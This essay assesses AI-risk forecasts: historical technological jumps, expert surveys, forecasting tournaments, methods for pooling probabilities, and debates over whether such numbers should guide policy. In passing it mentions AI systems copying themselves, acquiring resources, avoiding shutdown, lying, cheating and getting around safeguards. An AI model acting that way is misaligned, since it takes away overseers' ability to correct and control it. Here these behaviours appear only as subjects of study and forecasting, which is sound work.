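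AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found that 20 had at least one sudden jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had at least one equal to more than a century. Many of these jumps depend on patchy data or on how one draws the earlier trend, but ten events produced a jump of more than a century that clearly broke from the past. Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest, about 7,000 years of progress in the energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable produced about 2,000 years of progress in the speed of sending a message across the ocean.

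These counts exaggerate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even in this sample, each trend averaged only one clear jump of more than a century's progress per thousand years, or about a 7 percent chance over 75 years. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate check with looser criteria, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. Anyone who assumes that a huge, sudden advance will meet a particular missing condition needs better reasons than history provides. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers several reasons why AGI might be an exception and finds them uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

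But a jump of less than a century's progress can still matter. If superintelligence were otherwise expected in 2115, a jump of twenty years' progress would bring it forward to 2095, within a forecast that ends in 2100.

The choice of measure also affects what counts as a jump. AI Impacts found no clear sign that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper, so they were a huge jump in explosive power per pound but perhaps not per dollar. A new method can also matter without causing a jump, by making later progress faster. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year until around the time of the first jet-propelled car, and then by 164 a year. In AI, the study found no jump of more than ten years in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none from AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Yet AlexNet led much of the field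 to switch to deep learning, which greatly changed later progress in ways its error rate alone would not have shown.

### Advances that surprised the experts

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction releases neutrons that set off more. Szilard later had his patent on the idea kept secret, so the public did not know about it.

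The story of Rutherford and Szilard shows that an expert's "never" can be wrong, but it is weaker evidence that a missing condition can be met quickly. Szilard thought of the chain reaction without knowing which element would sustain it. Scientists discovered fission only in December 1938, and the first reactor ran four years later, about nine years after Szilard's idea. A missing idea in AI might take much less time to put into practice if it is software that runs on existing chips. People also remember Rutherford's remark because it was so wrong, and they have forgotten most of the expert dismissals that turned out to be right.

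Mathematics provides a better-documented surprise. In August and September 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by various dates. There are seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance by 2040. Less than a year after the survey closed, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

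The event did happen before 2040, so the result doesn't prove that the experts' 60 percent was unreasonable. But if the yearly chance was constant, 60 percent over fifteen years implies about a 6 percent chance of success in the first year. Forecasters on other platforms were not obviously better. Seventeen people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of December 2035 for a stricter version, in which an AI works independently and a journal publishes the proof after peer review.

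Outsiders had little warning. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year, using AI heavily, before a breakthrough on 15 August that they had not yet published. OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September and launched its own effort, encouraged by what it called a "step change in performance" in an unreleased model. Its agents had a solution in about 88 hours. Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI's effort drew on the pair's work. Who deserves credit doesn't affect the comparison with the forecast, because the experts' question also counted solutions reached with substantial help from AI.

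### Progress that came on time or late

Other forecasts have done well. Epoch AI compared the predictions that 421 people made for 2025 with what happened by the end of the year:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
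| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too optimistic about one and too pessimistic about the other two. They were less accurate about AI's consequences. They underestimated revenue by almost half, though part of that error came from an outdated starting figure. They gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high", which it did. But they did not always underestimate AI's effects, since they expected public concern about technology to grow far more than it did.

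The mathematics results show how little we can learn from a benchmark about its consequences. These forecasters predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025 almost perfectly. The Navier–Stokes result came nine months later, although a different panel had put the chance of no such success even by 2040 at 40 percent. Predicting benchmarks well also doesn't show that someone has the right date for superintelligence. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later.

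Many older predictions put AI milestones much too early. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, and the theorem also took decades. AI's success in mathematics came much later than Simon and Newell expected, but sooner than most experts expected in 2025.

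Self-driving cars are a more recent disappointment. In October 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but the trip did not happen by then. The arithmetic of the 50-step task helps to explain why such promises fail. A car that handles 99 percent of situations makes an impressive demonstration, but safe driving means handling a huge number of situations in a row, including rare ones. Engineers have to remove most of the remaining errors, and then most of what is left, before the car can do without a driver. A threshold like this produces a long delay before a system crosses it and a jump when it does, and people who watch demonstrations will underestimate the delay.

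This record is too thin to show that AI forecasts err mostly in one direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check how reliable its methods are. It also reports that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two large surveys of experts a year apart. Errors this large in both directions justify spreading an estimate over a wider range of dates, but not moving all of it later, as a discount for missing conditions would.

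### When steady inputs allow sudden effects

Steady growth in computing power and research can have sudden effects when a task fails unless every part works, when a better method can run on existing hardware, or when AI's output speeds up the next round of research. The effects are more likely to be gradual when they add up over many separate tasks, or when each improvement has to wait for something slow, such as building a factory or running a long experiment.

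The five conditions that critics say language models lack differ in how soon they could be met. Reliability is the most likely to produce a threshold effect, because correcting a few more mistakes per thousand steps could make long tasks feasible. Continual learning could come from a new method that works on existing models, like the one Liu tested, in which a model edited its own weights. If someone found a version that kept working for months, other developers might copy it quickly.

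A causal model of the physical world will probably take longer to show its full effect. Developers can train models on video with the chips they have, but robots have to be built and have to practise in real time. A breakthrough in simulation would weaken this argument, because a simulated robot can practise much faster than a real one.

It is harder to predict when the remaining two conditions will be met, because the evidence arrives late. Specialists may need years to decide whether a new concept explains anything, so an AI could be inventing useful concepts well before anyone can confirm it. The same is true of strategy and scientific judgement. Slow feedback supports the critic's case by making training harder, but it also leaves nobody with a reliable trend to extrapolate. A critic who expects one of these conditions to stay unmet for decades should be able to explain what will keep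 progress slow and why a new method could not get around it.

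## Weighing experts who disagree

Readers who can't judge such an explanation themselves usually turn to experts, who disagree widely. In one large survey, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers, depending on the wording, gave advanced AI at least a 10 percent chance of leading to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In another, 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their main worry about AI. People on each side of the argument quote the figure that suits them, but the figures don't conflict, because the researchers answered different questions.

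### What each survey asked

The higher figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The 3 percent figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London (UCL) survey by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked its LEAP panel about AGI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), reports interviews about AI that does AI research.

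| Source | Who answered, and when | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six leading AI journals and conferences, October 2023 | When could unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 authors of AI papers, June–July 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% of answers named existential risk |
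| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP Wave 8 | Panel of experts, April–May 2026 | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80% chance; median year 2050 if it happens |
| Field and colleagues | 25 AI researchers, August–September 2025 | Open interviews on automating AI research | 20 of 25 called it one of the most severe and urgent AI risks |

The UCL question measures priorities. Someone can put the risk of extinction at 10 percent and still worry most about fraud or unemployment, which they may regard as almost certain. No single worry was common, and even the top answer, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues classed another 4 percent of answers under alignment and control and 1 percent under disempowerment, so as many as 8.4 percent may have been thinking of something like a loss of human control.

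The 3 percent figure also doesn't show that researchers expect the missing conditions to stay unmet. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 percent disagreed, though the question didn't define AGI or give a date. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal" technology and that policymakers should concentrate on harms that already concern the public. That conclusion is about how much weight the risk should get, and someone could accept it without changing their estimate of the risk.

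In LEAP's Wave 8, the median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent. Assuming that it comes, the experts gave a 25 percent chance of it by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The survey defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the announcement gives a stricter definition, which compares AI with the top human performance.

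People who quote the LEAP forecast as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leave out the 20 percent chance that nobody meets the conditions for AGI this century. Multiplying each figure by 80 percent to include that chance gives roughly a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. These products are approximate because they combine medians and because the question was about what the panel will agree on. But a reader who takes the chance of arrival from LEAP has already allowed for the possibility that the conditions won't be met this century.

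Superintelligence would need a further step beyond machines that could do every task better than people. The median respondent to Grace's survey gave AI vastly better than humans at every profession a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years of such machines, and a 60 percent chance within thirty years.

### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. These are nearly the same event, since an occupation consists of tasks. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One difference is that, before giving their forecasts, the occupations group had to think about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then name a job that machines would be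 among the last to take over.

Even the format of the answer affects the estimate. Researchers who named the year in which the chance would reach 50 percent gave a date 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their answers implied a date 34 years away. The difference in format therefore moved the 50 percent date by 17 years, as much as if a critic had persuaded someone to push their date back by that amount.

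The questions about risk show a similar effect. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and the median answer was 5 percent. They asked another group for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. That is only one way AI could cause it, so the probability should be no higher, but the median answer was 10 percent. Mentioning a specific cause may have raised the estimates by making the catastrophe easier to imagine.

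Grace's team invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who declined after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already fear an existential catastrophe. Some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build machines that outperform people at every task. He said almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could foresee the future and conceals how uncertain and divided they are.

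AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has defended its methods in a public FAQ, and the paper also answers some of the criticism. Grace and colleagues gave random groups different wordings to show how much the wording mattered. They also asked about good outcomes, and in 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Even among the pessimists, 59 percent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Grace and colleagues agree that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that their predictions are not a "reliable guide to objective truth".

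Dietterich is right that an answer that assumes human-level AI is a conditional estimate, not a forecast. His objection doesn't apply to the 5 percent median, because the question behind it didn't tell respondents to assume anything about when or whether such AI would arrive. The effect of question wording on answers is a more serious problem for that figure, and it makes a difference between 5 and 10 percent in such surveys nearly meaningless.

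Some survey questions produce percentages that can't be converted into a probability. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed 111 national security experts for *AI and the Future of National Security*, with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached the limit they would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI. An expert who estimates the probability at 0.2 percent and sets a limit of 0.1 percent counts toward the 61 percent, and so does one who estimates it at 30 percent and sets a limit of 20 percent.

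### Who gets an invitation and who replies

About 14 percent of the researchers Grace's team invited took part. UCL invited 99,516 authors and used 4,260 responses, or about 4 percent. Low response rates matter when people's views affect whether they reply. Dietterich, for example, dropped out because he disliked the premise of the questions. Grace's team tried to limit the problem by saying little about the content beforehand and by paying participants, and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about traits such as nationality and seniority, but it can't rule out a difference in opinion between people of the same background who replied and those who didn't, because nobody knows what the other 86 percent think.

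The choice of whom to invite can matter even more. In all three of AI Impacts' large surveys, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected human-level AI significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. A survey with a different mix of the two groups would have given a different date, even with the same questions.

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* is an extreme case of selection. It reports the views of 59 people at a summit on existential security in February 2026. A critic in the comments complained that the organisers had created an echo chamber by choosing people partly for their shared ideas, giving them memos by central figures in the movement, and then polling them. The critic guessed that those invited represented about 30 percent of the thinking on the subject. The respondents' dates for AGI were much closer together than those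 of Grace's respondents. That may be partly because the milestone was narrower, but people who share ideas and reading would tend to agree anyway. The survey is a good source on what leaders in AI safety believe, but a reader who already knows their shared arguments should not count the 59 opinions as separate pieces of evidence.

An earlier survey by Severin Field asked 111 AI experts whether AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" and measured how familiar they were with the arguments for worry. About 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, a central part of Bostrom's argument. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

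Experts who know the arguments for AI risk may worry more because the arguments persuaded them, in which case we should give less weight to experts who haven't encountered those arguments. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who found the first few pages unconvincing may have stopped reading. We can't distinguish these explanations using a survey taken at one moment. Better evidence comes from tracking whether sceptics become more worried as they study the arguments.

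### Employers, money and inside knowledge

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, of whom seven were researchers at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere. The academics were more sceptical that using AI to do AI research would lead to explosive growth. The company researchers may know more, since they use models before the public does. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use, which would widen that advantage.

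Company researchers also have money at stake. An engineer with shares in an AI company gains when investors expect rapid progress and when regulators see little danger. These interests would push up their estimate of the chance that superintelligence arrives and push down their estimate of the chance of catastrophe if it does. The second effect fits the UCL results, in which researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Other experts have interests too. A professor whose methods have lost ground to large language models may be slow to accept that those models will succeed, and people who work for safety organisations depend on donors who think the danger is serious.

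A reader can't subtract these biases, because nobody has measured them. It helps more to look for people who argue against their own interests. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI development. The statement describes "a real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. Slower development could cost the signatories money, which makes their worry more credible. But rules that apply to everyone might also protect the companies already ahead. The statement also doesn't show what share of the staff disagreed or how probable the signatories think a catastrophe is.

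The divide that Field and colleagues found between companies and universities is suggestive at best, because their sample was only 25 people. They invited 182 researchers, found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and recruited ten through recommendations and contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who find the subject silly were unlikely to end up in the sample. That matters for the finding that 20 of the 25 consider automated AI research one of the most urgent risks, but less for the divide, since they used these recruitment methods for both groups.

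Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Gizmodo notes that Grace's respondents in 2023 were split over whether AI progress should speed up or slow down. The difference may not reflect a trend, because the two surveys could differ in their respondents and in the options given. Wanting a slowdown also doesn't imply a particular estimate of the risk. A researcher who puts the risk at 1 percent may want a slowdown because the stakes are so high, while a colleague who puts it at 20 percent may oppose one for fear that a less careful country would take the lead.

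### When opponents argue at length

If experts disagreed only because some of them hadn't heard the arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, first within their own group and later with the other. The institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

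People often misquote the tournament because it also included a question about extinction from all causes, for which the medians were 1 percent among superforecasters and 6 percent among experts. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, so all of these figures leave out a permanent loss of human control and are too narrow to serve as estimates of existential risk.

The institute's later adversarial collaboration brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and everyone in the concerned group was an expert in a relevant field. The sceptics' final estimate was 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's was 20 percent. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions about events before 2030 whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI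 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

These sceptics had studied the arguments and remained sceptical, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain the whole disagreement. Differences about the near future explain little of it. The two groups started from different assumptions. Sceptics thought a claim as extreme as human extinction needs very strong evidence, and they expected the world to change slowly and adapt along the way. The concerned group thought building something cleverer than people is dangerous unless someone can show it is safe. The groups were not far apart on the probability of a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, which included extinction and a collapse in population or well-being. The median estimate was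 30 percent among sceptics and 40 percent among the concerned.

In LEAP's Wave 8, held four years after the tournament and with a different panel, superforecasters gave AGI the same 80 percent chance of arriving this century as the experts, and a slightly earlier median year, 2047. If that is typical of superforecasters, their low risk estimates, which are well known among sceptics, come mainly from doubts about what would happen after AGI arrived and owe little to the conditions AI has yet to meet. Carlsmith's superforecasters showed the same pattern, so neither group's forecasts support a discount for missing conditions.

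### Whether track records can settle it

Another way to choose between experts is to check how accurate their past predictions were. Both groups in the persuasion tournament underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025.

LEAP has had similar surprises. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14 percent on a test of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one recent set of problems, although the problems change and later scores could be lower.

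During Wave 8, the panel forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

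In all these errors, progress was faster than forecast, which is some reason to raise the estimated chance that superintelligence arrives. The errors don't show who is right about extinction. Predicting a benchmark a year ahead takes knowledge of recent trends, but predicting how governments, companies and AI systems will behave in 2070 takes other skills, and nobody has a track record at it. When the institute later checked the tournament's short-term forecasts, it found no clear relation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of existential risk, so readers can't settle the question by trusting the forecasters who have been most accurate so far.

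Experts also differ in how much they change their views when evidence comes in. In both Wave 1 (summer 2025) and Wave 8 of LEAP, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months, the experts' average rose by 0.20, to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, to 7.89. Most respondents stayed within one point of their first answer.

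The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has moved its forecasts much further. In its timelines update of 10 November 2026, every author expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. Before the update, even the author with the earliest dates had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. In the update, their probabilities that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35 to 65 percent. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so the doubts about how to measure such speed-ups apply to these forecasts too.

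The gap between 2027 and LEAP's 2050 is large, even allowing for different milestones. Large panels tend to revise their forecasts slowly because some members follow the subject less closely than others, whereas the AI Futures Project's few authors study it full time and share much of their reasoning. That makes them quicker to notice a change but also more likely to make the same mistake. A great merit of their forecast is that everyone will know by the end of 2027 whether it was roughly right. The AI Futures Project also registers its shorter-range predictions in advance so that readers can check them, and invites others to do the same.

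### Turning several forecasts into one

Suppose that after all this a reader finds three experts equally credible, and that they put the risk at 0.1, 5 and 50 percent. The median is 5 percent and the arithmetic mean is 18.4 percent. A third method pools the odds. It converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplies the odds together, takes the cube root because there are three of them, and converts the result back:

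> 0.001 × 0.0526 × 1 ≈ 0.0000527, and the cube root is 0.0375
>
> pooled probability = 0.0375 / 1.0375 ≈ 3.6%

The highest of these answers is five times the lowest. Changing one expert's forecast shows how the methods differ:

| Forecasts | Median | Arithmetic mean | Pooled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 50% | 5% | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| 0.001%, 5%, 50% | 5% | 18.3% | 0.8% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 90% | 5% | 31.7% | 7.2% |

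The mean is the right answer if each of the three experts has a different theory of how AI will develop, exactly one theory is correct, and the reader gives each a one-in-three chance. The overall risk is then the sum of one-third of each forecast. The mean's weakness is that high forecasts dominate it. An expert who writes "50 percent" to mean "I have no idea" adds almost 17 percentage points to the result.

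Pooling the odds gives the difference between 0.1 and 1 percent the same weight as the difference between 1 and about 9 percent, which suits careful forecasters who mean their small numbers. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds also double, so the reader gets the same result by combining the forecasts before or after the discovery. The mean lacks this property. But pooling gives extremely confident experts great influence. The expert in the second row who says 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 cuts the combined estimate by more than three-quarters, and one who says zero reduces it to zero regardless of the other forecasts.

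Careless answers at either extreme have little effect on the median, which makes it a good choice for a survey of thousands of strangers. But it also doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from it. A median of 5 percent stays the same whether the most worried expert says 6 percent or 99 percent. In Grace and colleagues' survey, the median is 5 percent and the mean is about 16 percent, so the choice between them affects the headline figure.

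All three methods can go wrong when the experts know different things. Suppose that three people begin with a risk of 5 percent and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Each now estimates 9.5 percent, so all three methods give 9.5 percent. But someone who had all the evidence would double the odds three times and arrive at almost 30 percent. If the evidence were reassuring instead, the methods would give a figure that was too high. AI experts mostly read the same papers and test the same models, so their evidence overlaps a great deal and the correction for this error should usually be small. Company researchers with access to unreleased models are the most likely exception.

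For a handful of experts who hold rival theories, the mean seems the best of the three, provided that each has thought hard about the number. The mean for the two sides of the adversarial collaboration is about 10 percent, while pooling their odds gives 1.7 percent. The choice between these figures depends on how seriously one takes the difference between a sceptic's 0.12 percent and, say, 1 percent. Replacing 0.12 percent with 1 percent barely changes the mean but raises the pooled figure from 1.7 to 4.8 percent.

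### Why disagreement doesn't make the risk small

Wide disagreement among experts shows that at least some of them are badly wrong, which is a good reason to trust each of them less. It doesn't show whether their estimates are too high or too low, so it doesn't justify assuming that the risk is tiny, as people sometimes argue. To settle on 0.1 percent in the example, a reader has to be almost certain that the other two experts are mistaken. If the reader gives even a 10 percent chance to the theory of the expert who says 50 percent, the total risk is at least 5 percent. To stay below 1 percent, the reader would have to give that theory less than a 2 percent chance.

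The same reasoning doesn't justify a high number either. Someone who decides that expert opinion carries no information should return to the estimate they would have made without it. That estimate could reasonably be low, because species rarely die out, or higher, because nobody has built anything smarter than humans before. Either way, they would need to defend it on grounds other than the experts' disagreement.

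A reader who puts the risk at 10 percent may meet an equally informed and careful sceptic who puts it at 0.1 percent. Averaging the two probabilities would lower the reader's estimate to about 5 percent, and taking the geometric mean of the odds would lower it to about 1 percent. Before doing either, the reader should ask the sceptic which part of the estimate they disagree about. If the sceptic's figure is low because AI can't yet learn from experience or understand the physical world, and the reader has already lowered the chance that superintelligence arrives for those reasons, then combining the two estimates counts the missing conditions twice.

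## Deciding how much an uncertain probability should count

A reader who has settled on a probability of catastrophe still has to decide how far to act on it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't act on such numbers at all, though they don't object to researchers or companies making forecasts. Their concern is legitimacy, because a government that limits what people may do owes them a justification, and a number alone isn't one. If a government cited a 5 percent risk to stop developers from releasing models for anyone to download, the people who wanted those models could fairly ask how it arrived at that figure.

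### Where the numbers come from

Most risk estimates are based on past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, perhaps those in the same city. Choosing the comparison group, or reference class, always takes some intuition, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20 percent. Extinction by AI has no good reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether somebody will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

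A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power AGI needs by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. That assumption is much less reliable than the asteroid extrapolation, and it doesn't address whether people could control AGI.

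That leaves personal judgement, and the experts' judgements differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Track records don't settle whom to trust about extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor show that we can't even use them to tell whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. One reports it exactly, and the other never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. To be 95 percent sure which is better, a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

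Underestimates are easy to detect. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so anyone unsure of a small probability has a reason to round it up. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about AI are more likely to take up forecasting. They suspect that the published estimates are too high. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

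This is a strong reason not to present 5 percent to a parliament as a measurement, but a weaker reason to discount it, because an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. The scoring penalty can't have inflated the answers to ordinary surveys, because nobody scores them. And a critic who predicts that the remaining conditions for superintelligence will stay unmet until 2100 has no reference class either.

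The argument applies mostly to the conditional estimate, the chance of catastrophe once superintelligence exists. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting AI milestones if the milestone is clear and meaningful. When Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, they agreed with the number but thought the definition, which relied on graduate exams, was too weak to matter for policy. So a reader can accept their argument and still revise the chance that superintelligence arrives as evidence about the missing conditions comes in.

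They also hold that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. As a reader commented under the essay, that is a confident claim about a risk they say nobody can estimate. They avoid this difficulty in their main recommendation, which is that governments adopt policies that do some good across a wide range of possible levels of risk, including a negligible one.

A government can't avoid the choice by refusing to use a number, since doing nothing is also a decision. The philosopher Huw Price makes this point in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), adding that risk managers often have to extract rough, disputed probabilities from what experts tell them. Carlsmith gave figures because he thought they conveyed his view better than a phrase like "significant risk" and made disagreement more productive. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product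 manager at Metaculus, recommends forecasts alongside scenario planning and descriptions in words.

Numerical estimates can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. They would use that term only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

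### Whether good evidence would come in time

Ajeya Cotra is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but has some sympathy for their standard of evidence. In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even when they are informative. Such rules make science slow, but they let people with different starting assumptions agree on some facts. Cotra expects that if governments stopped insisting on scientific evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI carefully.

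The trouble with the usual norms is delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much the carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the planet, and Cotra estimates that scientists took about eighty more years to reach anything like a consensus. AI changes much faster than the climate, and METR's trial of coding tools was out of date before the group could repeat it properly. Cotra concludes that the usual norms "have a serious chance of getting us killed".

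Arrhenius's case shows that waiting for consensus can do harm, but he was a speculator whom later evidence vindicated, and policymakers in 1896 could not have known which speculators would prove right. Cotra's essay proposes faster research so that policymakers don't have to guess. Ten or fifteen years ago, people could only debate whether anyone would build AI agents or let them run unsupervised. Now researchers can study thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. Cotra thinks scientists have "a shot" at a consensus firm enough to justify serious technical standards, but doesn't say how likely that is. The science is unsettled partly because the systems are so new, so for someone deciding on a discount, the lack of consensus is only weak evidence that the danger is small.

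### A danger that nobody can describe

The political scientist James Fearon raises a more basic difficulty in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), where he asks how anyone can "constructively define" a thing that "by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) read this as a reason to discount the threat and reply that a thing can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger.

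The virus example shows that being ignorant of a threat doesn't protect people from it. It doesn't make superintelligence likely, since people have also failed to imagine many things that never came to exist. A better answer to Fearon is that a definition can state what a system achieves without describing how. In 1980, anyone could have defined a computer that beats the world chess champion, though nobody could have listed its moves. The usual definition of superintelligence also states what a system achieves, and it is clear enough for us to estimate the chance that such a system will arrive.

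Fearon's point is a stronger objection to the conditional estimate, because it is hard to forecast what a system will do when nobody can follow its reasoning. But that difficulty affects reassuring forecasts as much as alarming ones.

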